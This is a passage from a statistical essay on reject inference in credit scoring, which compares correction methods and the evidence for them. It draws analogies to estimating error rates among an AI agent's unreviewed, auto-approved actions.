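*Hard-cutoff labelling* needs one more input, an assumed default rate for the refused group. The analyst ranks the refused applicants by score and labels them as bad, starting with the worst, until the group reaches that rate. MathWorks uses 75%, which it describes both as the industry's general assumption and as subjective. In its example of 1,200 accepted and 161 refused applicants, this means labelling about 121 of the refused as bad.

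Applied to the invented lender's records, the methods give very different pictures of the same applicants:

| Treatment of refused applicants | Upper band | Lower band | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| All marked as bad | 24% | 84% | 54% |
| Predicted probability kept | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| More probable label | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Hard cutoff, 75% bad | 4% | 79% | 41.5% |

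Reclassification makes the two bands look equally safe, although accepted applicants in the lower band defaulted four times as often as those in the upper band. The hard cutoff exaggerates the difference because it assigns all 750 defaults to the lower band. Even if the overall default rate were correct, a cutoff would assign every default to the lowest-ranked applicants.

Etimova, Gregory and Marcheva (2013), staff of the credit bureau Experian, describe a more cautious variant in their presentation *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*. The analyst adds only the worst-scoring refused applicants, labels them as bad, and weights the data so that known defaults make up 70% of the bad cases and assigned defaults the other 30%. They warn that the new scorecard will largely replicate the old decisions.

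The equivalent for an agent log is to train a model on the 1,000 flagged actions and use it to infer labels for the auto-approved ones. That model would extrapolate from risky-looking actions, a fifth of which were wrong, to safe-looking ones, which are rare in its training data. If it gave the 9,000 auto-approved actions an average error probability of 10%, it would predict 900 errors, five times the estimate from the 100 that have already been labelled.

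### Self-learning

Self-learning repeats the extrapolation in rounds, each time labeling only the refused applicants with extreme scores. In the standard version, which Kozodoi and colleagues set out in 2019, the analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants, scores the refused ones, and accepts the model's label for those whose predicted probability is above a high threshold or below a low one. The analyst then adds these cases to the training data, refits the model, and repeats the process until every refused applicant has a label or a stopping rule is met.

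The procedure assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, but lenders use a scorecard to separate the applicants they accept, whose outcomes are known, from those they refuse. The first model is therefore least reliable on the refused applicants it has to label, and mistakes in one round become training data for the next.

In their 2024 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues try to contain this with *bias-aware self-learning*, which works as follows:

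1. An isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how unusual a case is by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, compares each refused applicant with the accepted ones. The analyst discards the refused applicants who are least like the accepted, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
2. The analyst draws a random sample of the remaining refused applicants and scores them with a logistic regression. The final scorecard uses boosted decision trees, which are more powerful, but logistic regression gives better-calibrated probabilities here and can extrapolate beyond the range of the accepted applicants.
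3. A share γ of the sample with the lowest predicted risk receives the label "good", and a share γθ with the highest predicted risk receives the label "bad". The *imbalance multiplier* θ is above 1 because the lender expects more defaults among refused applicants. With γ at 2% and θ at 2, a first round on 1,000 applicants adds 20 good cases and 40 bad ones. Later rounds reuse the score thresholds from this round.
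4. The analyst trains the boosted trees on the enlarged data and estimates their performance on a separate set of accepted and refused applicants. The rounds end when performance stops improving, when no more scores pass the thresholds, or at a preset maximum.

Step 4 needs outcomes for refused applicants, which nobody has. Kozodoi and colleagues instead draw a random label for each refused applicant, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard. They compute the performance measure, repeat the draw many times and average the results. The reliability of the stopping rule therefore depends on how accurate the earlier scorecard's probabilities are for refused applicants.

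Kozodoi and colleagues leave the most unusual refused applicants unlabelled because the noise from guessing their outcomes could outweigh the reduction in bias. They do not claim that the method removes the bias.

For an agent log, θ would have to be below 1, because an operator expects fewer errors among auto-approved actions than among flagged ones. Nearly all the added labels would then be "correct", and each round would lower the predicted risk of the kinds of action the rule already auto-approves.

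### Reweighting

Reweighting, which much of the credit literature calls augmentation, leaves refused applicants unlabeled and gives accepted applicants more weight to represent them. Suppose a score band contains 400 applicants, of whom the lender accepted 100, or 25%, and 12 of those defaulted. Each accepted applicant then counts 1/0.25 = 4 times, so the 12 defaults count as 48 out of 400. The band's default rate is still 12%, but the band is no longer underrepresented in the model's training data relative to bands where the lender accepted nearly everyone.

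In the usual procedure, as Ehrhardt and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants, divides its scores into bands of equal length, often ten, and finds the share of applicants accepted in each band. The analyst then refits the model, weighting each accepted applicant by the inverse of that share. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, instead fit a separate model of the lender's decision and weight each accepted applicant by the inverse of the predicted chance of acceptance. For the invented lender, the weights are 1.25 in the upper band and 5 in the lower. Applying them to the 80 observed defaults gives an estimated 250 defaults among all applicants, a rate of 12.5%, which is correct if labels are missing at random.

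Reweighting requires overlap as well as missing at random, because a band with no accepted applicants has nobody to weight. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that 180,903 (46%) of 390,644 Lending Club applications from 2012 had a credit score below 660, and that the lender funded none of them. A fitted model of acceptance can hide this lack of overlap, since a smooth curve may assign these applicants a small positive chance of acceptance even though the true chance was zero.

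The lender may also have recorded funded loans and refused applications differently. In Lending Club's files, the credit department may already have reduced the amount listed for a funded loan, while the amount listed for a refused application is what the applicant asked for. A model of the lender's decision could treat that difference in recording as a difference between applicants.

Even when a lender has accepted some risky applicants, a few of them may have to represent many refused ones. Banasik and Crook studied 6,446 applicants, treating 1,289 as accepted and 5,157 as refused. The lender had in fact accepted almost everyone, so outcomes were available even for those treated as refused. Only 167 of the accepted applicants were among the 5,157 with the lowest predicted chance of acceptance, so those 167 had to represent that whole group. In the lowest-ranked part of the group, 37 accepted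 applicants represented 4,641 people, about 125 each. Of the 167, 17 defaulted (10%), compared with 39% of the applicants treated as refused.

The correction for verification bias in the agent log was already a form of reweighting, because it counted each of the 100 labelled auto-approved actions 90 times. An operator who calculates separate weights for file edits, network requests and deletions cannot calculate one for any kind of action that nobody looked at.

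### Hand and Henley's argument

Hand and Henley doubted that a lender can learn anything about repayment from the applicants it refused. Let β stand for the coefficients of the repayment model and α for those of the acceptance model. If labels are missing at random and the two sets of coefficients are unrelated, the log-likelihood, which measures how well the coefficients fit the data, splits in two:

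log L(α, β) = Σ log P(Yᵢ | Xᵢ; β) + Σ log P(Dᵢ | Xᵢ; α)

The left-hand sum covers only accepted applicants, and the right-hand sum covers all applicants. Refused applicants appear only in the right-hand sum, which does not contain β, so adding more of them cannot change the estimate of β.

Suppose also that the model is *correctly specified*, meaning that some value of β gives the true default probability for every kind of applicant. The estimate from accepted applicants then approaches that value as their number grows. For example, points on one stretch of a straight line are enough to determine the rest. Knowing the refused applicants' outcomes would only make the estimate more precise.

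If labels are not missing at random, the estimate from accepted applicants is wrong for refused ones, even if it fits the records well. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite a proof by Molenberghs and colleagues (2008) that for every model in which labels are missing not at random, there is one in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. Any correction therefore needs information or assumptions from outside the data.

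Bücker reaches a similar conclusion about a correction that he and his co-authors published in 2013 for the German bank's credit applications. He now argues that those data do not identify what it was meant to correct for. Gayler (2017), in *A case study of reject inference*, makes the same objection to every method that uses only the lender's own outcomes, though he adds that people in the field generally believe these methods work well enough in practice.

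Hand and Henley acknowledged that the refused applicants' features can help if the analyst makes additional assumptions. In a mixture model, for example, the analyst assumes that the features of people who repay follow one bell-shaped distribution and those of people who default follow another. The refused applicants then help to locate the two distributions, because the features of all applicants together must be a mixture of them. The method fails if the real distributions have other shapes.

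By the same argument, an agent operator can use complete records of 9,000 auto-approved commands to measure how common each kind of command is, but not how often each kind is wrong.

### When the model is wrong

Hand and Henley's argument assumes a correctly specified model, but real scorecards are approximations. Banasik and Crook accordingly describe reweighting as a tacit admission that no single set of coefficients fits all applicants. An approximate model's coefficients depend on which applicants have the most influence on the fit, and reweighting changes which applicants those are.

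Take three groups of 1,000 applicants whose true default rates are 4%, 8% and 36%. The lender accepts 900 from the safest group, 500 from the middle one and 100 from the riskiest, choosing by lot within each group. Labels are therefore missing at random, and there is overlap. The analyst numbers the groups 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line by least squares, although the risk rises along a curve. If the accepted applicants' default rates match the true ones, the results are:

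| Group | True default rate | Line fitted to accepted applicants | Line after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Middle | 8% | 13.0% | 16% |
| Riskiest | 36% | 23.4% | 32% |

Without weights, the line underestimates the riskiest group's rate by almost 13 percentage points. Reweighting counts the 100 accepted applicants in this group as 1,000, which reduces that error to 4 points but makes the other two estimates worse. The mean squared error over all 3,000 applicants falls by about half. The weights use only the number of refused applicants in each group, not their outcomes. If the analyst had estimated a separate rate for each group, the model would have been correct and the weights would not have changed the estimates.

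Ehrhardt and colleagues accept that reweighting has the right target when the model is wrong, but they doubt that it helps in practice. The analyst must also estimate the chance of acceptance, and errors in that estimate may cancel the benefit. The weighted fit is also noisier because it depends heavily on a few cases. If an operator retrained a simple risk score and gave each of the 100 labelled auto-approved actions a weight of 90, the score would fit ordinary, safe-looking work better, but the result would depend largely on the 2 errors among those actions.

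### Parcelling

Parcelling allows for the possibility that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. It needs the scores of both groups, the accepted applicants' outcomes and a risk multiplier for each score band. Suppose a band has 200 accepted applicants, of whom 20 (10%) defaulted, and 100 refused ones. With a multiplier of 1.5, the analyst assumes a default rate of 15% for the refused applicants, picks 15 of them at random to label as bad and labels the other 85 as good. The model then trains on all 300 applicants, with 35 of them labelled as bad.

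The analyst has to choose the multiplier, because the same records fit a multiplier of 1, which gives 10 bad cases among the refused, and a multiplier of 3, which gives 30. Ehrhardt, who worked at the French bank Crédit Agricole, and his colleagues call these multipliers "prudence factors" and describe 1.15 as common in-house practice. The factors express a belief about how well staff spotted bad risks using information outside the file. Analysts cannot estimate how well staff did this from the records, or test it.

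Experian's staff manually make a similar adjustment to extrapolated probabilities. Etimova and colleagues require the odds of repayment among accepted applicants to be three to six times the inferred odds among refused ones. If 5% of a lender's accepted applicants default, this rule allows an inferred default rate of about 14% to 24% among those it refused. Etimova and colleagues list subjectivity among the method's disadvantages.

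Kozodoi and colleagues note that parcelling can work when labels are missing not at random, provided that the analyst chooses the right multipliers. Even the assumption that the multipliers exceed 1 can be wrong. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that some applicants without a loan were accepted but never returned the contract, perhaps because another lender made them a better offer. Staff also sometimes fund an applicant whom the scorecard refused, because they have seen evidence that the person is a good risk. The right multipliers therefore depend on how each lender works.

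An operator could estimate the error rate for the 8,900 auto-approved actions that nobody saw by applying a multiplier to the observed 2%. The rates of 0.5% and 4% tried earlier correspond to multipliers of 0.25 and 2. Parcelling makes the assumed multiplier explicit but provides no way to choose it.

### Modelling the lender's decision

Selection models try to estimate how much the lender's private information mattered, so that the analyst does not have to assume a number. They use the features of all applicants, the lender's decisions and the accepted applicants' outcomes. The economist James Heckman developed the approach in the 1970s for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, and Meng and Schmidt adapted it in 1985 to outcomes that either happen or do not, such as default. Their version is the *bivariate probit model with sample selection*, which Feelders sets out as two equations.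 With default as the outcome, they are

D* = Xα + ε, and the lender approves if D* ≥ 0

Y* = Xβ + υ, and the applicant would default if Y* ≥ 0

Nobody observes D* or Y* directly. The error ε contains every influence on the decision that the acceptance equation omits, and υ contains every influence on repayment that the repayment equation omits. The model assumes that the two errors follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the labels are missing at random. If loan officers saw something reassuring that the file omits, it raised the chance of approval and lowered the chance of default, so ρ is negative.

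To see what ρ does, suppose a lender approves half of all applicants of a certain kind, and half of all applicants of that kind would default. These rates are unusually high, but they make the arithmetic exact. If ρ = 0, 50% of the accepted applicants and 50% of the refused would default. If ρ = −0.5, one third of the accepted and two thirds of the refused would default.

Heckman's method estimates the equations in two stages. The analyst first fits the acceptance equation to all applicants and uses it to compute, for each accepted one,

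λ = φ(Xα) / Φ(Xα)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. This λ is the average value of ε among accepted applicants with those features. It is close to zero for people whom the lender almost always approves, and large for people who looked like refusals but got the loan, since something outside the file must have spoken for them. The analyst then regresses the accepted applicants' outcomes on their features and λ. If the coefficient on λ is not zero, the hidden reasons for approval also affected the outcome.

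The bivariate probit model estimates the acceptance and outcome equations together by maximum likelihood. For an accepted applicant, the likelihood includes the joint probability of being accepted and having the observed outcome, while for a refused applicant it includes only the probability of refusal.

The estimate is credible only if some recorded variable affects acceptance but has no direct effect on repayment. Banasik and Crook call it vital that the acceptance equation include variables that the repayment equation leaves out. Without such a variable, λ depends on the same features that already appear in the repayment equation, and only the assumed bell curve separates its effect from theirs. Nobody can check that curve for refused applicants, so the estimate still relies on outside information, now an assumption about the shape of the errors instead of a multiplier.

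Banasik and Crook also consider the possible reasons for a refusal and find that the bivariate probit model helps only when the lender used information that affects repayment and appears in neither equation, as when an officer overrides the score on a hunch that turns out to be right. The model does not help if the lender follows a written rule and the acceptance equation reproduces it exactly. Suppose the rule refuses everyone with a County Court Judgment, and the repayment equation leaves judgments out. The refused applicants are then riskier than their other features suggest, so the labels are missing not at random. But the acceptance equation's error term, ε, is zero for everyone, so there is no correlation between the two equations' errors to estimate. Adding judgments to the repayment equation would not help either, because no accepted applicant has one.

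Flagging every action above a fixed score for review also follows a written rule, so a selection model cannot correct for it. The model would be better suited to auto-approved actions that people looked at because something seemed wrong. To use it there, the operator would need a recorded fact that affects whether anyone looks but not whether the action is wrong. One candidate is whether the user was at the keyboard, though a user who is present may also steer the agent away from mistakes.

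### Borrowing another lender's record

Many refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may know how that went. Etimova and colleagues call the method *bureau referencing*. For each refused applicant, they looked for signs of a similar application to another lender in the three months before or after. They found either a new account or only a search, which is a record that another lender had checked the applicant's credit history. They then assigned labels by a fixed rule:

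| What the bureau's records showed | Label | Share of refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| New account, fewer than three missed payments in 12 months | Good | 10–15% |
| New account, three or more missed payments | Bad | 1–2% |
| Search but no new account | Bad | 33–44% |
| Neither | Indeterminate | 45–50% |

Repayment was observed only for applicants in the first two rows, who make up at most 17% of those refused. Almost all the bad labels come from the third row, where the only evidence is that the applicant seems to have tried elsewhere and not got a loan. At the midpoint of each range, the default rate among refused applicants who got credit elsewhere is about 11%. Counting the third-row applicants as bad raises the bad rate among all labelled refusals to about 76%. Etimova and colleagues ask whether this is too harsh.

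The method assumes that people repay another lender as they would have repaid this one, although the other loan may have been smaller, more expensive or of a different type. It also introduces a second round of selection. Another lender chose to accept the applicants who have a new account, so they are probably better risks than the rest of the refused. Labelling applicants who were refused again as bad is meant to correct for this, but it treats another lender's refusal as if it were a default.

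A cheaper variant, which Etimova and colleagues call *outcome scoring*, uses a general credit score taken at the end of the observation period. The analyst calculates the default rate of accepted applicants at each score and applies it to refused applicants with the same score. This assumes that the later score means the same thing for people who got the loan and people who did not.

Borrowed records show how refused applicants themselves behaved, which is the information Hand and Henley said was missing. Gayler used such records to show how misleading extrapolation from accepted applicants had been in one data set. But Ehrhardt and colleagues note that French lenders have no credit-bureau information of this kind, and *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adds that buying it may be unrealistic for some institutions.

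The nearest equivalent for an auto-approved agent action is evidence from another system, such as a failed test or a reverted change. An operator who uses this evidence must also decide how to count ambiguous cases. A developer who later rewrites a file that the agent edited may be correcting a mistake or just doing the next piece of work, and the rule for counting rewrites could change the estimated error rate more than all the clear cases combined.

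## Does reject inference work when the true outcomes are known?

In most tests that could compare its predictions with refused applicants' real outcomes, reject inference recovered little or none of the accuracy that lenders lose by ignoring those applicants. Few studies can run such a test. Most test the corrected scorecard on accepted applicants, the same biased sample the correction is meant to address, so they cannot show whether it improves or worsens predictions for refused applicants.

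Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier empirical studies of reject inference and mark only seven as having a test sample that represents all applicants. Four of those seven use data from a single British lender.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

For a period in 1997, this lender accepted nearly everyone who applied for one of its credit products, absorbing the losses to get complete repayment data. Of the 12,208 applicants, 4,226 (35%) defaulted, meaning their accounts went to debt recovery within a year. The lender also recorded which applicants it would normally have refused, about a third of the total.

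Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (2004), trained one scorecard on applicants the lender would normally have accepted and another on a sample of all applicants. They tested both on 4,069 other applicants, including some the lender would normally have rejected. The AUC, which measures how well a scorecard ranks applicants by risk, was 0.782 for the first scorecard and 0.784 for the second. A correction could therefore improve the AUC very little, and reweighting lowered it to 0.777. The gap between the scorecards was probably small because the lender was not very selective. Nearly 30% of the applicants it would have accepted defaulted, so the first scorecard's training data still included many defaulters.

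To see what would happen at a stricter lender, Crook and Banasik simulated the refusals. They fitted a model of default to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, as a stand-in for the lender's old scorecard, and used it to score the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. They sorted these into five bands of nearly equal size, from the safest, where 11% defaulted, to the riskiest, where 55% did. They treated only the safest band as accepted, then the safest two, and so on. The old scorecard used four variables that the new one could not, including the time since the applicant's last County Court Judgment, so the simulated refusals depended partly on information missing from the new scorecard.

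*Lean Models and Reject Inference* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) gives these results for a new scorecard with 26 variables. The last three columns show the share of applicants the scorecard correctly classified as good or bad.

| Share of applicants accepted | Default rate among accepted | Tested on accepted applicants | Tested on all applicants | Reweighted, tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
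| 20% | 10.8% | 87.9% | 69.1% | 68.5% |
| 40% | 15.1% | 83.6% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 80.3% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| 80% | 28.0% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| 100% | 33.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The strictest lender would think its scorecard was right for 88% of applicants, when the true figure is 69%. Even 88% is slightly worse than predicting that nobody defaults, which would be right for 89% of the accepted applicants. That prediction is right for 66.6% of all applicants. The strict lender's scorecard beats it by 2.5 percentage points, and a scorecard trained on everyone beats it by 7.8. Leaving out the refused applicants therefore lost about two thirds of the accuracy a scorecard could have added. Some of that loss may come from having less data, since the strict lender trained on 1,289 applicants, of whom 139 defaulted, and the complete scorecard trained on 6,446.

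Reweighting recovered none of the loss at the three stricter lenders. Its effects in the table are all below one point, and Banasik and Crook estimate that it would take a difference of about two points to rule out chance. Reweighting did clearer damage in Crook and Banasik's earlier version, which coded the variables differently and measured AUC. It lowered the AUC from 0.782 to 0.737 when the lender accepted 20% of applicants, and from 0.793 to 0.710 when the lender accepted 40%. A few accepted applicants again had to represent most of the refused applicants.

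Other corrections did no better. When Crook and Banasik labelled the refused applicants by extrapolation and refitted the scorecard, the share classified correctly changed by at most half a percentage point. They called this method "both useless and harmless". Banasik, Crook and Thomas had tried the bivariate probit model on the same data in 2003. There was a modest amount of accuracy to recover, and the model recovered only a little of it, according to Banasik and Crook's 2007 summary of that study.

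Knowing the default rate for all applicants helped more than any of these methods. If the lender that accepted 40% of applicants knew this rate and chose its cutoff so that the scorecard predicted that many defaults, accuracy would rise from 69.9% to 73.0%. That closes most of the gap to 74.4% without changing the scorecard's coefficients. At the lender that accepted 20%, knowing the rate would add only 0.9 points, because that scorecard also ranked applicants poorly. Crook and Banasik concluded that useful reject inference depends on a good estimate of the overall default rate. Their estimate from extrapolation was not accurate enough to help.

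For an agent operator, the equivalent number is the error rate across all actions. The operator can estimate it by having people check a random sample of auto-approved actions, whereas a lender has to make loans to applicants it would otherwise refuse.

A small difference in accuracy can also hide large differences in who gets a loan. With the cutoff set to the true overall default rate, the strictest lender's scorecard and the complete one each predicted 1,076 defaults among the 3,222 test applicants, but they agreed on only 758. Each would therefore have rejected 318 people whom the other accepted, although the complete scorecard correctly identified only 72 more defaulters.

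Banasik and Crook expected reject inference to help simple scorecards more, because a scorecard with many variables might average out its errors. They repeated the test with every number of variables from 4 to 26 and found no such pattern, although reweighting helped the four-variable scorecard at the strictest lender.

The evidence is more encouraging for methods that add new outcomes. Crook and Banasik cite work on business leases by Ash and Meester (2002), who used credit-bureau records of how refused applicants had repaid other lenders. The predicted share of bad risks was considerably closer to the actual share than it was without reject inference.

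### Loans approved at random

Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications without scoring them, in order to build an unbiased test set. Kozodoi and colleagues combined these with 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted after scoring and 18,047 that it had refused. The default rate was 39% among applicants accepted after scoring and 66% among those approved at random.

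These counts cannot all describe the same population. Even if every refused applicant in the file had defaulted, the default rate for all scored applicants would be 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. The file probably leaves out many refusals, because its counts imply that Monedo accepted 69% of applications, while the paper gives a historical acceptance rate of 20% to 40%. At those acceptance rates, an overall default rate of 66% would mean that 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted.

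Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards with and without each correction and tested them on the randomly approved loans. The last column below shows the default rate among the applicants each scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
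| All marked as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-stage Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Several standard methods did worse than leaving the refused applicants out. Marking them all as bad did the most harm, even though most of them probably were bad risks. Reweighting would have prevented about 4 defaults in every 1,000 loans, and bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, would have prevented about 18. Their method's advantage was statistically significant, but they tested it only on one lender's data, which had 2,409 features per applicant, and the gains were smaller when they used fewer features.

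In tests on simulated applicants, the method recovered on average about a quarter of the accuracy lost by training only on accepted applicants. It helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. The best versions labelled only about 3% to 9% of the refused applicants, because errors in the guessed labels cancelled much of the benefit of labelling more. A Heckman model did better only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the old scorecard's decisions, and it predicted very badly when overrides were rare.

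### Correcting the test instead of the training

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger benefit in correcting how a lender tests its scorecard. Their procedure, *Bayesian evaluation*, is also used to decide when to stop bias-aware self-learning. The analyst combines accepted and refused applicants in one test set, in the same proportions as among all applicants. The analyst then assigns each refused applicant a *prior*, an assumed probability of default, usually from the lender's scorecard at the time. The computer draws random outcomes from these priors, calculates the new scorecard's performance, and repeats both steps until the average result stops changing.

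On the Monedo data, the typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.123 when the test used only accepted applicants and 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. For the default rate among accepted applicants, the typical error fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the test set made little difference, with errors of 0.128 and 3.2 points. In the simulations, the default rate estimated from accepted applicants was 1.4%, while the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 points to 9, which is still large.

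Despite its name, the procedure never updates the prior, so its answer depends on the prior the operator chooses. In the agent log, if the operator gives each of the 8,900 unseen actions a 2% chance of being wrong, the review rule's recall averages 53%, as in the earlier correction, and nearly all draws put it between 49% and 57%. That narrow range reflects only random variation between draws. Priors of 0.5% and 4% give the earlier estimates of 81% and 36%.

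A wrong prior can still be better than none. If the true recall is 53%, all of these estimates are closer to it than the 99% from the uncorrected log. Kozodoi and colleagues found the same in simulations with deliberately corrupted priors. But the risk score under test is unsuitable as the prior, because the test would then assume that the score is right about the actions in question. Many risk scores are also unsuitable because they only rank actions by danger, so a score of 0.3 need not mean a 30% chance of error.

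Better testing pays off when the lender acts on it. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what it is owed on each default, the expected profit per loan in dollars is about

65 − 220 × (default rate)

and the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 30%. Suppose it considers accepting more applicants and expects 25% of the loans to default, for a profit of $10 each. If the true rate is 32%, it loses about $5 on each loan instead. Testing only on accepted applicants makes this mistake more likely.

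Kozodoi and colleagues report that using the Bayesian evaluation method to choose an acceptance rate between 10% and 50% added $29.27 of profit per loan, compared with $2.97 from correcting the training data. They describe the $29.27 as an improvement of about 8% in profit, but it is actually about 8% of the $375 loan. It also exceeds the maximum gain they report elsewhere, 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 per loan. The $2.97 matches the advantage of bias-aware self-learning over reweighting. The same formula gives self-learning an advantage of $3.89 over leaving refused applicants out. The tenfold difference is therefore unreliable, although the largest reported gain from better evaluation still exceeds the largest gain from better training, which was 2.07 cents per dollar. A lender that never changes its acceptance rate would not get the gain from better evaluation.

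Repeated retraining can raise a rule's accuracy while it misses more errors. If the 2% error rate holds for all auto-approved actions in the agent log, the review rule sorts 90.2% of actions correctly. Suppose that after retraining it flags only 200 actions, half of them wrong. Its accuracy rises to 96.2%, but its recall falls from 53% to 26%, and 800 actions that used to get labels no longer do. More rounds of retraining may not fix this. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, a lender retrained its scorecard on accepted applicants 500 times, and the default rate among those it accepted averaged 6 points higher than with a scorecard trained on everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method. The analyst sets a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment for each refused applicant, and the new model must perform well even if the refused applicants turn out as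 unfavourably as those limits allow. They prove a bound on how far each retrained model can be from the one that complete data would give, and the bound tightens as more applicants get labels or the assumed ranges narrow.

### Can another recorded feature replace the missing outcomes?

Some statisticians try to estimate the effect of the lender's private information with a *shadow variable*. This is a recorded feature that predicts repayment but has no separate effect on the lender's decision. It is almost the reverse of what a selection model needs, which is a feature that affects acceptance but not repayment. If W is the shadow variable, it must satisfy the *exclusion* condition

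P(D=1 | X, Y, W) = P(D=1 | X, Y)

In words, among applicants with the same other features and the same outcome, W does not change the chance of acceptance.

An invented example shows how this can reveal the missing outcomes. A lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two regions and pays no attention to region. Its loan officers can partly tell good risks from bad, so they accept half of the people who would repay and a quarter of those who would default. The analyst does not know these two rates and sees only the following:

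| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 400 | 300 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 50 | 100 |
| Refused | 550 | 600 |

Let each accepted applicant who repaid stand for u applicants, and each who defaulted stand for v. Because region does not affect acceptance, u and v are the same in both places:

400u + 50v = 1,000

300u + 100v = 1,000

The solution is u = 2 and v = 4, so the 150 recorded defaults represent 600 among all applicants. The default rate among all applicants is therefore 30%, compared with 18% among those accepted.

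The answer depends on the exclusion condition. The same counts would appear if the lender had accepted 45% of northern applicants and 40% of southern applicants at random. The default rate for all applicants would then be 18%, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two explanations.

The two regions must also have clearly different default rates. Suppose the true rates were 20% in the north and 22% in the south, so that the southern counts were 390 repaid and 55 defaulted. The equations would correctly give an overall default rate of 21%. But if chance had produced 52 southern defaults instead of 55, the equations would give 39%, and with 60 defaults they would give 12%.

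Bücker found this weakness in his reanalysis of the German bank's 9,780 applications. The shadow variable in the earlier analysis predicted default so poorly that the data gave almost no information about how well the bank had spotted bad risks. The best estimate was that a good risk's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad risk. A 95% confidence set that allows for the weak shadow variable runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

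None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked better. Four passed a test of exclusion but barely predicted default. The credit-bureau score predicted default but was among the three that violated exclusion most. In the Lending Club data, every characteristic failed the test.

The bank's data also had poor overlap. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so in a weighted analysis one accepted applicant counted as 307 applicants. Bücker calculates that the weighted data hold only as much information as 3.5% of the applications, or about 340. Leaving out the new customers raises this figure, but their missing outcomes matter most.

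Bücker proves that the lack of a usable shadow variable follows from how lenders build scorecards. Suppose a lender uses the scorecard that best predicts default, and a better score always raises the chance of acceptance. A feature can then affect acceptance only through the score. Any feature that changes the score also changes the chance of acceptance, which violates exclusion. A feature that leaves the score unchanged does not help to predict default, since the best scorecard would otherwise use it. Neither kind of feature can serve as a shadow variable.

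A feature that the scorecard uses only in part is no better. In Bücker's calculations, a feature's predictive value stayed at about 1.3 times its violation of exclusion until the scorecard couldn't use the relevant part of the feature at all. For example, a scorecard that can only add up features might miss a risk that is high at both extremes of age, and the square of age could then predict default without affecting acceptance. A usable variable might also exist if the analyst studies a different outcome from the one the lender predicted, or if the lender built its scorecard on a different population. Manual overrides don't help, because they give features more ways to affect acceptance.

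The same objection applies to a feature in an agent's risk score if the score determines which actions people review. If deleting files raises the score and therefore the chance of review, deletion cannot be a shadow variable. Agent operators may have more candidate shadow variables than lenders do, because a risk score often measures how much damage an action could cause, and some features that predict mistakes, perhaps including the programming language of an edited file, have little to do with damage. But if people never review actions that score below a fixed threshold, no shadow variable can supply the outcomes of those actions.

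A shadow variable could help only with the auto-approved actions that people looked at because something seemed wrong. It would have to predict errors without influencing what caught their attention. If the operator secretly assigned sessions at random to two versions of the agent, the version might qualify, provided one made more mistakes and users did not react to other differences between them. In the example log, the two versions would have only 2 errors between them, far too few to solve the equations reliably.

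## Can differences between decision-makers reveal the missing outcomes?

Judges in the same courthouse often disagree about whom to release. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, these disagreements reveal some of the missing outcomes, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court then finds out whether they return. *Leniency* is the share of comparable cases that a judge releases or a lender approves. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) list doctors, bail judges, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers among the experts who disagree about similar cases.

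An invented court has two groups of judges, whose caseloads are alike apart from chance. The lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss a hearing. The strict judges release 70 of every 100, and 12 of the 70 miss a hearing. From the strict judges' records alone, we can tell only that between 12 and 42 of every 100 defendants would miss a hearing if the court released everyone. The lenient judges' records narrow that range to between 18 and 28. Because the caseloads are alike, the narrower range also applies to the strict judges' defendants, so between 6 and 16 of the 30 people they detain would have missed a hearing.

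The judge's identity is the kind of variable that selection models require and lenders rarely have. It affects whether a defendant is released and, if the design is sound, affects whether the defendant returns to court only through that decision.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes contraction as a way to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing what detained people would have done. In the invented court it works as follows:

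1. The analyst takes the cases of the most lenient judges, who released 90 of every 100 defendants.
2. An algorithm trained on other cases ranks those 90 by predicted risk.
3. The analyst pretends to detain the 20 whom the algorithm ranks riskiest. That leaves 70 released, the same number as under the strict judges.
4. Nine of those 20 had missed a hearing, so 9 of the original 18 missed hearings remain.
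5. The analyst compares this with the strict judges' record, which is 12 missed hearings at the same release rate.

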